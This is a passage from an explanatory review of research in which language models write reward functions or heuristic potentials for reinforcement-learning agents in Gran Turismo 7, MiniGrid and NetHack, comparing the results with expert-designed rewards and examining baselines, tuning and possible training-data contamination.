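In the final test, each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 built-in opponents. The researchers counted an agent as finishing last if it spent too long in collisions or off the track. They set the limits from the worst of five Sophy agents, so Sophy passed by definition, which favours the expert.

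| | Full method | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose agent stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches whose agent placed better than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full method reliably produced an agent that raced cleanly, and sometimes one that was better than Sophy. The best agent averaged 243 metres behind the leading car, compared with 318 for Sophy and 549 for a human player ranked in the world's top 5%. But that agent came from the best of ten searches, and only three of the ten beat Sophy. This doesn't show that the model was worse than the expert, because three or fewer wins would happen about one time in six if each search had an even chance, so "competitive with the expert" is a fair description of the result.

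The search was small by Eureka's standards. It trained 20 policies for a fifth of the usual length, equivalent to four full runs, and the final policy took one more. This still required a lot of computing, since a full run takes about ten days on one A100 chip and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

The expert still had a role. Without a person's comments, seven of the ten final agents broke the limits, a difference far too large to be chance. The researchers had also carefully named and explained the variables GPT-4o could use. They tested only one car on one track, whereas Sophy's designers may have wanted a reward that works more widely.

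GPT-4o probably did not copy Sophy's reward, although Sony had published an article about Sophy's sportsmanship in 2022. The generated rewards correlated only weakly with Sophy's. The correlation rose when the researchers adjusted the weights to make the two match, but clear differences remained. Similarity to Sophy's reward also had little correlation with how well an agent placed (−0.18).

### MiniGrid: tuning changes the baseline

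MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Wang and colleagues ran the same five conditions on it as on their robot tasks, again with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the drafts. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | Curiosity (RND) | Hand-written | One draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8% | 13.2% | 99.9% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
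| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 10.4% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

Revised drafts clearly beat no added reward on the middle three tasks and on a maze task not shown. Extra training doesn't explain this, because when agents with no added reward trained for the same total number of episodes, their success on the larger DoorKey rose only to 4.7%. In FourRooms, where the agent just has to find a goal, every added reward lowered the average.

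The curiosity column is misleading for the smaller DoorKey task. Wang and colleagues had set the curiosity bonus to a strength of 0.1 for every task. They later tried three strengths on the two DoorKey tasks, and RND solved the smaller one every time with a strength of 0.01. On the larger one, RND never exceeded 0.9%. Of these two tasks, the model therefore keeps its advantage over curiosity only on the larger. Nobody retuned the bonus for the remaining seven tasks, so wins there show only that the model beat a bonus with an arbitrary strength.

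The model's clear win over the hand-written reward is on KeyCorridor, but Haiku's 86.7% there is unstable. A rerun with five seeds reached only 55.2%, and another without the game's text descriptions of events reached 86.8%. The better evidence is from Claude Opus 5, whose single drafts averaged 84.2% in the later test with matched prompts, 55 points and more than six standard errors above the hand-written reward. Because this is an average and not the best of many attempts, it is a real win over that particular reward.

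How far this result extends to experts in general is less clear. The comparison covers one task and one human-written function, and the prompt for Opus 5 included expert advice, such as rewarding each milestone only once. On the larger DoorKey, the hand-written reward already succeeded every time, so no model could have improved on its success rate.

### Heuristics as potentials

A language model can also supply a heuristic for rating situations in a game instead of writing a complete reward. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach. The heuristic can serve as the potential in potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

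The significance of a gain from such a potential depends on what it is compared with. In DoorKey, the simplest potential is closeness to the goal, but the goal is behind a locked door, and if the key is in the opposite direction, the agent loses reward for fetching it. A better potential is 0 at the start, 1 once the agent holds the key and 2 once the door is open.

A model with the information that keys open doors could suggest this milestone potential, as could almost anyone who has played a game. If the potential beats no shaping, the hint was useful, and if it also beats the distance rule, the model had the steps in the right order. Testing whether the model designs better milestone potentials than a person requires comparing its potential with one the person designed.

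The cost also depends on whether the model writes code once or rates situations one by one. Writing code once is cheap. For example, Wang and colleagues estimate that all the model calls in their matched-prompt test, which covered 60 pairs of runs, cost $9.49. The cost of rating situations grows with the variety of the game, as it did in NetHack.

### What the models already knew

Klissarov and colleagues checked whether Llama 2 could describe NetHack accurately before they used it. It correctly described many of the rules and the goal of retrieving the Amulet of Yendor. FLAN-T5, an older model, called NetHack a first-person shooter. The researchers chose the model that described the game correctly and left unfamiliar games to future work, so they tested their method, Motif, on a game that almost certainly appeared in Llama 2's training data.

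Llama 2 could use this knowledge. Agents trained on its judgements scored well even when the prompt named no goals or good moves, although the one-sentence hint improved them considerably. But the game's messages also contain strong hints. A reader who had never heard of NetHack would probably guess that "Welcome to experience level 4" is good news, as it would be in almost any game.

A fairer test of reasoning would change what the game's messages imply. In a modified NetHack where gold was poisonous, a model relying on the usual strategy would still reward collecting it, even if the prompt explained the change. The opposite-goal experiments come close, since both Motif and ONI could turn agents away from normal play, but they changed the player's aims without changing the rules.

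Wang and colleagues say they can't determine whether their models had seen MiniGrid's descriptions or code. Their matched-prompt test compares ways of using a model on a known type of task, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a new type.

In a small test of new goals in a familiar game, Gran Turismo 7, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues asked their system for one agent that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible. One search produced each behaviour, judging by how the cars drove. No one had tried to train either behaviour in this game before, so GPT-4o could not have copied an existing reward for it, but there was also no expert's reward to compare its rewards with.
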